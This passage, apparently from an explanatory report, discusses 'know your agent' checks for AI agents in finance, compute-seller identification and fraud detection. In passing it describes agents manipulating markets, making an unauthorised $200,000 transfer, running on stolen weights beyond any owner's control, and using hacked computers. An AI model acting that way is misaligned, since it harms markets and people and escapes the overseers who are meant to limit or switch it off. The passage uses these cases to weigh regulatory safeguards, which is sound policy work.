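The chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, has asked whether finance needs "know your agent" checks. The phrase adapts "know your customer", the rule that makes banks and exchanges identify their customers. The checks might establish who is responsible for an agent's actions, how much it may spend, and who can switch it off.

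This would help most with agents that have honest owners. In the Bankr case, a spending limit registered with the wallet could have stopped a $200,000 transfer. A court would also know whom to question when a trading agent manipulates a market. But an agent that runs on stolen weights has no owner to register, and it can make payments from an address that looks like anyone else's. Marino and Juels warn that an AI's transactions may be hard to tell from a person's, and suggest adapting fraud-detection software to recognise agents too.

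A rule could instead apply to sellers, by requiring companies that rent out large amounts of computing to identify every customer. An unregistered agent with millions in stablecoins could then still have trouble buying computing, which is what it needs most. The rule would have to apply in many countries, since an agent can rent a server anywhere, and it would not cover computers that the agent has broken into.
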